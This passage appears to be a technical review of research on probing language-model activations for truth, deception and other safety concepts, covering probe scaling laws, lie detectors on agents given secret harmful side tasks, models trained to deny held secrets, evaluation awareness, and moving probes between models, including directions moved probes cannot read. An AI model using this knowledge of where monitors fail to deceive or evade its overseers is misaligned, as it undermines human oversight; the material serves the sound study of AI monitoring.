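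### Separation depends on what the model knows

Vicidomini compared datasets on one model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, using pairs of statements that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". A single truth direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.938 on 45 very common facts, 0.795 on CounterFact, a collection of factual statements, and 0.656 on the more ambiguous TruthfulQA. Vicidomini attributes the differences to the model's knowledge of the facts and describes those in CounterFact as often known, but the model completed only 32% of a sample correctly. That test underestimates knowledge, because a model that has learned a fact can still continue the sentence another way. The datasets also differ in ambiguity and subject matter.

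Knowledge can raise a probe's score with no change in geometry. Suppose a model perfectly separates the facts it knows and gives the same middling score to true and false versions of every other fact. A random true statement then ties with a random false one only if the model knows neither fact. If it knows a share k of the facts, the AUROC is

1 − (1 − k)²/2.

A small model that knows 60% of the facts would score 0.92, and a large one that knows 90% would score 0.995.

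Vicidomini's measurements on CounterFact allow a rough comparison with real models:

| Model | Width | Facts completed correctly | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, full probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 896 | 28% | 0.705 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 32% | 0.792 | 0.854 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2,048 | 38% | 0.831 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 2,048 | 32% | 0.790 | 0.848 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 36% | 0.777 | 0.875 |
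| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 2,304 | 34% | 0.876 | 0.883 |

From Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B, the formula predicts a rise from 0.74 to 0.81, a little over half of the full probe's actual gain. Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming version of the 3B model, is as wide as the ordinary 3B model but completes only as many facts as the 1.5B model. Its scores almost exactly match those of the 1.5B model, as expected if scores depended on knowledge rather than width. The evidence is weak, though, because the Coder model's scores are less than two standard errors below those of the ordinary 3B model.

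For Gemma, by contrast, instruction tuning raised the score of the single direction by 0.10, although the model completed no more facts and the full probe hardly improved. The model already contained the information, and tuning concentrated more of it in one direction. A model's internal geometry can therefore change while its size and knowledge stay about the same.

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that true and false statements became harder to separate when they were reworded to be less like the models' training text, even though their meaning stayed the same. A larger model could therefore seem to have a cleaner truth direction because it recognises more ways of stating the same fact.

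### Emotion in models of different widths

In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) compared how four models represent positive and negative situations, a distinction that doesn't require factual recall. They used short descriptions, such as receiving an invitation from someone you like or waiting for a friend who never arrives, and projected the models' last-layer activations onto the two directions of greatest variation. Positive and negative situations formed distinct clusters in the two models wider than 3,000 dimensions and overlapped heavily in the two narrower ones. Linear probes tested on emotions they hadn't been trained on were also clearly more accurate in models wider than 2,000 dimensions.

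Missing facts can't easily explain this result, but a better understanding of the situations could. The models also came from different families, so they differed in more than width. The overlap in the narrower models doesn't by itself show that they lacked an emotion direction, because a concept can be linearly separable without appearing in the two directions of greatest variation.

### How to separate geometry from knowledge

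A decisive experiment would compare models on facts they recall equally well. Researchers could take a family of models trained on the same text, ask each model about every fact in several wordings, and keep only the facts that all the models get right every time. A larger model might still assign higher probability to the correct answers, so the researchers would also need to match the facts on that probability. They would then train probes at every layer of each model, using the same number of statements for each model, and test the probes on other topics and on negations.

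The table shows what the two explanations predict in the simplest case. The small model has learned 60% of the facts, and its association feature is stronger than its truth feature. Under one explanation, the large model has learned 90% of the facts and its feature geometry is unchanged. Under the other, it has learned the same 60%, but its truth feature is now stronger than its association feature. All the probes are trained on affirmative statements.

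| Test | Small model | Large model, more knowledge | Large model, cleaner geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts, affirmative | 0.92 | 0.995 | 0.92 |
| Shared facts, affirmative | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shared facts, negated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Real results would be less extreme, but the negated statements would still be the most informative test. If larger models lost their whole advantage on the shared facts, their greater knowledge would be the better explanation for that advantage. If their probes still transferred better to negations and new topics, the geometry must differ too.

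Researchers could also control knowledge directly by teaching every model the same invented facts, such as the birthplaces of imaginary people, until all recall them equally well. They would train a probe on real facts before this teaching, then use it afterwards to classify statements about the invented ones. Because the teaching could move the truth direction, they would also need to retest the probe on the real facts. Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout training, which allows a check that takes less compute. Researchers could compare an early checkpoint of a large model with a late checkpoint of a smaller one that completes the same facts.

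## A scaling law for safety probes

Truth is one of several concepts that a safety monitor might need to detect. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) measured how a probe's error depends on model size and the number of labelled examples, using six such concepts. Error fell with size so regularly that they could forecast it for the next model in a family. Their controls make it unlikely that probes do better on larger models only because they have more numbers to read, but the controls don't fully show whether the improvement comes from cleaner geometry or greater knowledge. Most studies of deception also find better probes on larger models, though none of them fits these scaling laws to a model's own lies.

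### Six tasks made of near-identical pairs

Many public safety datasets are too easy for this purpose. On 14 of them, Wu and Wei tried a classifier that only counts words and ignores their order, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1. They therefore built six datasets of *minimal pairs*, two texts that match except for the words that decide the label. One pair from the truth dataset is:

- "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army." (true)
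- "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps." (false)

The wrong answer is always the right answer for somebody else, which makes the words alone a poor clue. The other five tasks are:

- *Sycophancy.* A user makes a true or false claim, and the assistant agrees in the same words either way. The probe must detect agreement with a false claim.
- *Policy violation.* The same content appears with a rule that it breaks or with one that it doesn't.
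- *General harm.* A harmful request has a harmless twin, such as printing passable "twenty pound" notes and printing passable "stage money" notes.
- *Jailbreak.* The same kind of request appears inside text meant to talk a model out of its safety training.
- *Prompt injection.* The request appears in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page.

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used ten training set sizes, from 32 to a million labels, and tested each probe on 36,000 new examples. In the truth dataset, the test examples also used relations absent from training, such as who is married to whom.

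They compared two designs. The *last-token probe* is a logistic regression on one layer's activations at the final token. The *CC++ probe*, named after the safety system Constitutional Classifiers++, uses activations from every layer at every token and takes the highest smoothed score. On Qwen2.5 7B, the last-token probe has 3,584 weights and the CC++ probe has 100,352.

### The size law

Wu and Wei define a probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. On truth, with a million labels, the error of the CC++ probe fell from 0.18 on Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 on Qwen2.5 72B. With both axes on a logarithmic scale, the results for the seven sizes lie close to a straight line, which means that

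E(N) = A·N^(−α),

where N is the number of parameters in billions. The constant A = 0.15 is the error at one billion parameters, and α = 0.22 sets how fast the error falls. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22) = 0.86. Halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large. No model's error was more than 0.012 from the fitted line.

### The label law

With very few labels, every probe does little better than guessing. As labels are added, the error falls and levels off near E(N), which Wu and Wei call the model's *floor*. The most that a probe can gain over guessing is therefore 0.5 − E(N). Let D₀ be the number of labels that brings half of this gain. Wu and Wei assume that the share of the gain still missing after D labels is

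D₀/(D + D₀).

This is 1 with no labels and ½ at D₀ labels, and it approaches 0 as labels accumulate. It fitted best of the four single-constant curves tried.

The number of labels needed for half the gain dropped from about 8,200 on the 0.5B model to 240 on the 72B model, roughly in proportion to 1/√N. Writing D₀ as B/√N and multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by √N gives

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B/(B + D√N),

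with B = 3,400 for truth on Qwen2.5. A model four times as large thus needs half as many labels to achieve the same share of its possible gain.

For example, Qwen2.5 7B has 7.62 billion parameters. With 10,000 labels:

- The floor is 0.15 × 7.62^(−0.22) = 0.096.
- √7.62 is 2.76, so the share of the gain still missing is 3,400/(3,400 + 27,600) = 0.11.
- The predicted error is 0.096 + (0.5 − 0.096) × 0.11 = 0.14.

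The real probe did worse than predicted. Its error reached 0.20 at about 6,200 labels and 0.15 only at about 16,000, so at 10,000 labels it was between the two. One reason is that D₀ does not fall smoothly as models grow. The 7B model needed about 2,100 labels for half its gain, while the 3B model needed fewer than 1,000. Across all 70 combinations of model size and label count, the predictions were typically off by 0.030 and at most by 0.115.

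The last-token probe follows the same size law with different constants. Its error falls more gradually as labels are added, so its label law needs one more constant. It does better than the CC++ probe when labels are scarce. Among the Qwen2.5 models, the CC++ probe overtook it at about 10,000 labels for the three largest and about 32,000 for the others.

### How far the laws carry over

The same two formulas fit the CC++ probe in all five families, but the constants differ widely. The table gives the results for truth.

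| Family | Number of sizes | Error multiplied by, per doubling of size | Labels for half the gain at 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 4 | 0.76 | 140 |
| Gemma 4 | 4 | 0.79 | 440 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 0.86 | 1,200 |
| OLMo 3 | 2 | 0.89 | 1,000 |
| Ministral 3 | 3 | 0.93 | 510 |

The last two slopes are uncertain because they rest on few model sizes. When Wu and Wei estimated α from pairs of neighbouring Qwen2.5 models, they got values from −0.08 to 0.57. The negative value means the larger model in one pair gave a slightly worse probe. Estimates from groups of four neighbouring sizes ranged from 0.17 to 0.25.

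The slope also depends on the task. In Qwen2.5, doubling model size reduced the error by 25% for general harm and sycophancy, and by 11% to 14% for the other four tasks. The fit was loosest for policy violation, where models were on average 0.016 from the line, compared with 0.005 to 0.010 for the other tasks. Wu and Wei suspect that the policy violation labels are noisier because they mix human votes, listed categories and judgments by language models. In Gemma 4, doubling model size reduced the policy violation error by only about 3%. Error still fell with size in all 30 combinations of task and model family, with both probe designs.

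To test the laws, Wu and Wei fitted them to at least the three smallest models in a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With a million labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error and 97% were within 0.05. But 0.02 is a large miss when the error itself is 0.06. In relative terms, the median miss was 19%, compared with 26% for assuming that the next model would be no better than the last. The laws had a clearer advantage when predicting the error of much larger models. When the size law was fitted to Qwen2.5 models up to 3B, 68% of its predictions for the 32B and 72B models were within 0.02, compared with 23% for assuming no change.

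Forecasts were less accurate with fewer labels. From 32 to a million labels, only 47% of predictions for the next size were within 0.02. The laws are therefore better at predicting how good a probe can become than how many labels getting there will take.

For mixture-of-experts models, it is unclear whether the formulas should use the active or the total parameter count. Wu and Wei could compare only two such models with dense models of the same family. Both had errors between those expected from the two counts, closer to the error expected from the total count.

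### Does a wider model just give the probe more inputs?

Wu and Wei trained a new probe on every model, so their laws describe how readable a concept is in each model but don't show whether two models represent it in the same direction. A concept could become more readable as models grow because the probe has more inputs, because the model has learned more, or because the model has cleaner representations of what it has learned.

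Qwen2.5 72B is about nine times as wide as the 0.5B model (8,192 dimensions compared with 896), and its CC++ probe has 30 times as many weights. The larger probe needed far fewer labels, even though a probe with more weights would normally need more. Something about the larger model's activations must make the concept easier to find.

Two Qwen2.5 models offer a closer comparison, because the 14B and 32B models have the same width. On each of the six tasks, the 32B model needed fewer labels to reach the lowest of Wu and Wei's target errors that both models reached. On truth, for example, it reached an error of 0.10 with 9,900 labels, while the 14B model needed 17,000. The inputs still differ somewhat, since the 32B model has a third more layers for the CC++ probe to read.

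Wu and Wei ran the last-token probe on training checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B, which all give the probe the same number of inputs. The probe's error on truth fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released model. The released 32B model had an error of 0.072, so the error fell more during the 7B model's training than it did from the released 7B model to the 32B.

Extra width could still contribute. When Wu and Wei compared models across families, width predicted the CC++ probe's error about as well as parameter count did. Compressing every model's activations to the same number of dimensions before training the probes would test this directly, but Wu and Wei report no such test. They also ran no *control tasks*, in which a probe learns arbitrary labels to show how much it can learn without help from the model's representation.

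### Does a larger model just know more?

Many of the facts in the truth dataset are obscure, so small models probably don't know them. In the simple model of knowledge used earlier for truth probes, a language model that knows a share k of the facts has an error of (1 − k)²/2. Increasing k from 40% to 67% would reduce the error from 0.18 to 0.056 with no change in geometry.

The sycophancy dataset partly controls for differences in factual knowledge. Wu and Wei wanted claims that every model could correctly judge as true or false, so they kept only pairs for which the smallest Qwen2.5 chat model judged both statements correctly. The trend was steeper on this dataset than for truth, with each doubling in model size multiplying the error by 0.75 rather than 0.86. If missing facts caused the trend, it should have been weaker here, which suggests that larger models differ in more than the number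 of facts they have learned.

However, many of the pairs that the small model got past the filter could be lucky guesses. A model that answered yes or no at random would judge both statements correctly for one pair in four, and the small model did so for only about one in eight. The two tasks also differ in wording, which could affect the slope.

The error for general harm fell just as steeply, even though detecting it doesn't depend on remembering facts about people. It does depend on comprehension, since a model has to understand what stage money is, for example, to tell a harmless request from a harmful one.

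Tuning a model to be an assistant also makes truth easier for a probe to detect. At every size of Qwen2.5, probes had a lower error on the chat model than on the base model. With 100,000 labels, the chat model's error was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's. Tuning doesn't change a model's width and probably adds few facts of this kind, so a plausible cause is that it organises existing knowledge better. The lower error also means that scaling laws fitted to base models don't carry over directly to the chat models that developers monitor. These laws overestimated the chat models' error in all 56 comparisons, by 0.084 on average.

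Even if geometry explains part of the trend, the laws measure how well concepts separate, not how much their directions overlap. The two can differ, as in the "cat" and "happy" example.

### Probes for deception

None of the six datasets contains text that the subject model wrote. Even the assistant's replies in the sycophancy dataset are fixed. A deception monitor has to read the model's own output, and these datasets don't test whether larger models also give better probes on that kind of text.

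The trend for lies written by others resembles Wu and Wei's. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports scores of 0.981, 0.989, 0.993 and 0.995 for a lie detector on models with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. If we read these as AUROCs, each doubling multiplies the error by about 0.8 on average, which is within the range Wu and Wei found for truth. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to Llama models of up to 405 billion parameters and to six sizes of Qwen3. AUROC tended to rise with size and was above 0.98 for every model.

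Those detectors were much less reliable on text written by the model itself. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on other models' responses and tested it on an 8B model's own responses. With a threshold low enough to catch nearly all lies, the detector also flagged more than half of the truthful responses. Training it on the model's own responses largely fixed this.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, instructed 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie in answer to trivia questions. They used only questions that the model answered correctly when not told to lie, so missing facts are a less likely explanation for their results. Two kinds of activation probe were more accurate on more capable models, but so were two detectors that don't read activations, one based on the probabilities of the model's answers and the other on its written reasoning.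 More capable models may therefore have lied more consistently or more openly when told to, which would help every detector whether or not the models' features were more disentangled.

Detectors that read only text can also get worse as models grow. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, told models to hide what they knew about a topic, such as athletes, and then asked them for short stories about other things. Classifiers that read the stories became less accurate at identifying which models were hiding something as the models grew, and did no better than chance above 70 billion parameters. The stories contained no lies about the hidden topic, which makes this a harder test than Cooney and colleagues' trivia questions. Ashok and colleagues did not test whether activation probes would do better.

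In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) tested probes on deceptive arguments generated by Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy was at chance on 1.5B models and 70–80% on models above 7B. It exceeded 90% on versions of the larger models trained for reasoning, so training mattered as well as size. To find more deception directions, they removed each one they found and trained a new probe on what was left. This gave 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B. As with the truth directions that Yu and colleagues found, deception doesn't seem to reduce to a single direction in larger models, although wider models also have room for more such directions.

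### Probes on agents' own actions

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to real monitoring. They trained probes on about 153,000 conversations, nearly all written by other models or by people, in which an assistant either told the truth or said something it should have known was false. They then gave AI agents a task and secret instructions to do a harmful side task. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

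In both the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 families, almost every probe improved with model size. Most had an AUROC above 0.90 on the largest model of each family, and all did far worse on the smallest. Probes for actions that a model takes itself therefore also get better as models grow, at least when someone has told the model to misbehave.

The label law doesn't extend so well. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active on each token. Even if we count only the active parameters, the constant for truth in Qwen3.5 implies that 3,000 labels would bring 97% of the possible gain. A different task will have a different constant, but the probes in *Telling FIBS* were still improving at 153,000 labels. This is probably because the agents' tasks differ so much from the training conversations. Wu and Wei's laws describe tests on the same kind of text as the training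 examples, where a probe stops improving after far fewer labels.

*Telling FIBS* also tested probes on falsehoods that models tell without being instructed to lie, using politically sensitive questions that models developed in China often answer falsely. Probes did worst on the smallest of the six models. On the other five, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98. These scores are too close to the maximum to show whether probes continue to improve as models get larger.

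Lies that researchers train into a model are harder to detect than lies they prompt it to tell. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned models with 27 billion parameters to hold a secret, such as a belief about the user's gender, and to deny it when asked. The AUROC of their two activation probes fell from 0.91 and 0.87 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues did better with more training data and probes that read several layers, scoring above 0.90 on five of eight such models. All these models were the same size, so neither experiment shows whether trained-in lies become easier to detect as models grow.

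### Evaluation awareness

The clearest exception to the trend comes from probes that measure whether a model can tell it is being tested. This ability matters because a deceptive model might behave well only during tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) studied 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and argued that these probes improve as a power law of model size. Its analysis left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous.

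Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, included Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. The table shows the AUROC at each model's best layer.

| Family | Smallest to largest model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B, 27B | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
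| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 0.87, 0.69 |

Qwen2.5 shows no steady trend, and in the other two families the larger models gave worse probes. Wu and Wei found that error fell on all six of their tasks in Qwen2.5, so the difference must come from the concept or the method. Manek built each probe from only 203 pairs of prompts, by subtracting one average from the other, and tested it on a separate dataset and at different token positions. A low score could therefore mean that the probe transferred badly, even if the model represented the distinction clearly.

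Another reason for doubt is that Manek's best score for Qwen2.5 14B came from the activations entering the first layer, whereas Wu and Wei's last-token probes worked best between 64% and 80% of the way through every Qwen2.5 model. The activations entering the first layer contain only the vectors of individual tokens, so a probe there can detect which words a prompt contains, but not whether the model represents the prompt as a test. Manek's results show that a probe built from a small dataset can get worse as models grow, but they are weak evidence that larger models represent this distinction less cleanly.

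## Moving a probe from a small model to a larger one

The probe experiments so far trained a new probe on every model, which can take thousands of labelled examples each time. A developer who already has a good probe on a small model would rather move it to the larger one. To do this, researchers usually fit a linear map between the two models' activations and use it to translate the probe. Moved probes usually keep most of their accuracy. Moved steering vectors are less predictable, since some work as well as the larger model's own vectors and others fail completely. Few of the tests involve models that differ greatly in size.

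### Why a probe cannot be copied

A linear probe has one weight for each entry in the activation vector. A probe for Pythia 70M has 512 weights, but an activation in Pythia 160M has 768 entries, so the probe cannot be applied to it. Equal widths would not be enough, because the coordinates of the residual stream are arbitrary. The 17th entry in one model has no particular connection with the 17th entry in another.

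A steering vector copied from one model to another can fail even when the models have the same width. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, tested steering vectors on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which both have width 4,096. One vector was meant to make a model more willing to let people change its goals. Llama 2 gave the willing answer an average probability of 64% without steering and 91% with its own vector. Llama 3.1's vector also gave 91% when it went through a fitted map, but only 56% when copied unchanged. A random map gave 50%, the same as guessing between the two answers. Copying a probe fails in the same way, and Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report an AUROC of 0.48 for a probe copied between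 two models of equal width.

There is a theoretical reason to expect a linear map to work. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, consider two models that give every possible next token the same score on every text. Let h_A and h_B be their final activations and U_A and U_B the matrices that turn these into scores, so that U_B h_B = U_A h_A. If the columns of U_B are independent, some matrix P undoes U_B, and multiplying both sides by P gives

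h_B = (P U_A) h_A.

The two models' activations therefore differ only by a linear map. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose predictions nearly agree. But a large model predicts text better than a small one, and monitors usually read earlier layers, which the theorem doesn't cover. Experiments are needed to determine whether a linear map is good enough there.

### Fitting the map

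Let h_S be the small model's activation at a chosen layer and h_L the large model's. Researchers run the same texts, which need no labels, through both models, save both activations for each text, and find the matrix M and constant vector c that minimise the sum of ‖h_S − M h_L − c‖².

If the small model's probe reads w·h_S + b, replacing h_S with its estimate gives

w·(M h_L + c) + b = (Mᵀw)·h_L + (w·c + b).

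Moving a linear probe from a small model to a larger one requires a map from the large model's activations to the small model's. If that map sends x to Mx + c, and the original probe has weights w and constant b, then the moved probe has weights Mᵀw and constant w·c + b.

Suppose the small model has two dimensions and the large one has three. Let the rows of M be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), let c = (1, 0), and let the small model's probe be w = (2, −1) with b = 0. Then

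Mᵀw = 2 × (1, 0, 1) − 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, −1, 1),

and the new constant is w·c = 2. If a text gives the large model the activation (1, 2, 3), the map estimates the small model's activation as (5, 5), which the original probe reads as 10 − 5 = 5. The moved probe gets the same result directly, 2 − 2 + 3 + 2 = 5.

The moved probe estimates what the small model's probe would output on the same text. If the map between the two models were perfect, the moved probe would be exactly as accurate as the small model's probe, no matter how much more information the large model represents.

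Steering vectors follow a different rule from probes. If the map from small to large is h_L ≈ N h_S + e, then adding v to h_S changes h_L by N v, because the constant e cancels. In the example, suppose N turns (p, q) into (p, q, 0). The vector (2, −1) then becomes (2, −1, 0) as a steering vector but (2, −1, 1) as a probe. The two rules agree when the map only rotates the activations.

### Directions that moved probes cannot read

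Every moved probe is a weighted sum of the rows of M, and M has one row for each dimension of the small model. So however many probes we move, they span a subspace of the larger model with at most as many dimensions as the small model has.

In the example, every moved probe has the form (p, q, p + q), so its dot product with (1, 1, −1) is p + q − (p + q) = 0. Suppose the large model represents some feature by adding (1, 1, −1), which changes the activation from (1, 2, 3) to (2, 3, 2). Every moved probe gives the same reading before and after, although a probe trained on the large model could easily detect the change. Lee and Kondor call the directions that a set of probes cannot detect the set's *probe-invisible subspace*.

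A probe moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B can't read at least 1,280 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions. If the probe moves from a model of width 2,048 to one of width 8,192, it can't read at least three-quarters of the dimensions. A feature's direction will usually lie partly outside the unreadable dimensions, and the probe may detect a feature that lies entirely within them through other features that occur with it. But the probe may also miss more than the widths imply, because the fit only has to predict the small model's activations. It may not preserve a feature that the small model doesn't represent, even if the two widths are equal.

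In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) mapped the larger model's activations down to the small model's width and back up, then let the larger model finish its prediction. The experiment shows how much of the larger model's activations can survive this bottleneck.

| Models | Widths | Small model's loss | Large model's loss | Large model's loss after the round trip |
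|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 512 and 768 | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 768 and 1,024 | 3.07 | 2.77 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2,304 and 3,584 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.66 |

In GPT-2, the round trip barely worsens text prediction. In Gemma 2, the 9B model predicts text worse after the round trip than the 2B model does. The test favours the maps, because training penalised each pair when one map failed to undo the other. Average loss also provides little information about rare features, because they affect few predictions.

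### Probes within one model family

Chen and colleagues moved probes from layer 3 of Pythia 70M to layer 4 of Pythia 160M. They fitted the maps on 180,000 samples of web text and chose the layer in the larger model whose activations correlated best with those of the smaller one. A moved probe on the full activations reached about the same accuracy as one trained directly on the 160M model, on average over eight classification datasets.

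When probes that read only 1 to 50 SAE latents were moved to the larger model, they did clearly better than probes on random latents on most datasets, but they did poorly at classifying programming languages and human languages. Retraining the probe on the same moved latents restored almost all the accuracy, so the latents had kept the relevant information and the old probe's weights caused the failure.

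Lee and Kondor moved a sentiment probe from Pythia 70M to two larger models. Its AUROC was 98.5% of that of the target model's own probe at 160M and 98.9% at 410M. These percentages understate the loss, because guessing already scores 0.5. If the target's own probe had an AUROC of 0.9, the moved probe would score 0.887 at 160M and keep about 97% of the improvement over guessing. The loss is still small, and it was no larger at 410M than at 160M.

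### Moved probes against the target's own

The most careful comparison is Sadeghi and Becker's *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), though its models are close in size. They used a layer about 44% of the way through each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted the maps on 12,800 neutral texts from Wikipedia and tested two concepts: the truth of answers to TruthfulQA questions and the sentiment of Yelp reviews.

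Each probe was the difference between the average activations of the two classes, adjusted for how much the activations varied within each class. Each steering vector was the same difference without the adjustment. To compare steering vectors fairly, the researchers scaled them so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

The table shows the three moves to a larger model. For probes, it gives the share of the target's above-chance AUROC that the moved probe kept. For steering, it gives the moved vector's effect as a share of the effect of the target's own vector.

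| Move | Truth, probe | Truth, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B to Qwen 9B | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 8B to Gemma 12B | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen 9B to Gemma 12B | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |

Moves in the other direction gave similar results, with probes keeping between 83% and 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target's own probe. Errors can still rise a lot at these percentages. The targets' own probes had AUROCs of about 0.97, so keeping 81–91% means an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93, and the error (1 − AUROC) rises from about 0.03 to between 0.07 and 0.12.

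Sadeghi and Becker therefore also measured the distance between the two classes' average scores, relative to the spread within each class. On this scale, moved probes kept 65–79%. They did better than steering vectors in 9 of the 12 comparisons, down from 11 by AUROC. The comparisons are not independent, because the same three models appear in all of them. AUROC and steering effect are also different quantities.

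Part of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts used to test the concepts. A probe can still work when the overall fit is poor, because it depends on only one direction being mapped accurately.

The choice of rule made a large difference. Probes moved into Gemma by the steering rule kept at most 17% of the above-chance AUROC, and one did worse than guessing. A map restricted to rotation, for which both rules give the same result, did about as well as the correct rule in 10 of 12 cases. It did worse in the other two, both of which were sentiment probes moved into Gemma.

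Even within a single model, the best truth probes, when used as steering vectors, changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the plain difference between averages did. A probe moved to a larger model may therefore steer poorly but still be a good detector.

### Languages that moved and languages that did not

Chen and colleagues tested steering between Gemma 2 2B and 9B with vectors meant to make a model answer in one of 20 European languages. Each vector was the difference between average activations on the target language and on English, computed from 100 pairs of translated texts. They gave the model 163 prompts that didn't ask for a particular language and counted how many answers were in the target language. The table shows the results for six of the languages.

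| Language | 2B with its own vector | 9B with its own vector | 9B with the 2B model's vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 55% | 0% |
| French | 83% | 9% | 69% |

Moved vectors worked more than half the time for German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese. They worked 31% of the time for Swedish, 14% for Danish and at most 4% for the other twelve languages. For Greek, each model had a direction that steered it well, but the map did not turn one into the other.

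Vectors tended to move better for languages that were more common in the web text the researchers used to fit the map. We would expect this from a least-squares fit, because getting a direction right reduces the error only a little if the activations seldom vary along it. A map could fail for the same reason on any concept that is rare in its training text.

The French result needs a different explanation. For nine languages, the 9B model's own vectors worked less than 10% of the time, although the 2B model's own vectors worked for all nine. These languages are listed consecutively in the results, so a fault in that part of the experiment seems more likely than something the languages have in common. Across all 20 languages, the averages are 32% for the 9B model's own vectors and 22% for moved ones. Without those nine, they are 54% and 18%, a much larger drop from moving the vectors.

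Moving vectors down from 9B to 2B worked somewhat better. Across the remaining eleven languages, the 2B model's own vectors averaged 49% and the moved ones averaged 26%. The downward map also worked better than the upward one. When the researchers fed mapped activations from the 9B model into the later layers of the 2B model, loss was 8% above normal, compared with 39% in the other direction. Moving a probe up to a larger model uses the downward map, which may be one reason that probes move up more reliably than steering vectors do.

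The researchers also moved vectors for following instructions, such as instructions about the format of an answer, between the chat versions of the same two models. The results were weaker, and the researchers suspect this is because the vectors depend on special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The map's training text contained none of these tokens.

### Other steering vectors

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, used the same two sizes of Gemma 2 and reached a more favourable conclusion. They proposed that models trained on similar data represent parts of one shared set of features, so a linear map should connect the models' representations. They fitted maps on ten million tokens of text, adding conversations for the chat models. A vector that reduced refusals, moved from the smaller model to the 9B model, had about the same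 effect as the 9B model's own vector, although each point in that comparison averages only 15 answers. On multiple-choice tests of behaviour, the effects of moved vectors on individual questions correlated strongly with those of the 9B model's own vectors for most tasks.

The paper's formula for moving a steering vector also adds the map's constant term, which should cancel. This term is the same for every behaviour, so part of each moved vector is unrelated to the behaviour the vector is meant to change.

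Another part of their evidence is weaker than it seems. They fitted a linear map between the latent directions of two SAEs, one for each model, with 16,384 latents each, and interpreted a total error of about 114 as a close fit. If every direction has length 1, as is standard for these SAEs, a map that explained nothing would have an error of √16,384 = 128. Because the map had 3,584 inputs, it would explain 3,584/16,384, or 22%, of the squared length even if the two sets of directions were unrelated, leaving an error of √(16,384 × 0.78) ≈ 113. The result therefore doesn't show that the two sets are related. Pairing the latents by number would also hide a real relationship, because latents in separately trained SAEs come in no common order.

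A map can also come from the models' weights alone. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, compared the cosines between 20,000 token vectors across models in the same family. The cosines were strongly correlated across models in GPT-2 and in the output matrices of Llama 3, but much less so in Gemma 2. They then fitted a map between the output vectors for 100,000 tokens and used it to move steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, from Llama 3 1B and 3B to 8B. In most cases, as they increased the steering strength, the effect followed a similar curve to that of the 8B model's own vector. Vectors for reducing toxic text also transferred between GPT-2 models.

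This success is somewhat surprising, because output vectors are applied to activations just as probes are. A map between the two models' output vectors therefore follows the rule for moving probes, not the rule for moving steering vectors. It would still work for steering vectors if the models' coordinates differ mainly by a rotation, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that a rotation was usually enough to move probes. Lee and colleagues tested the map only on steering vectors, but it should work at least as well for probes.

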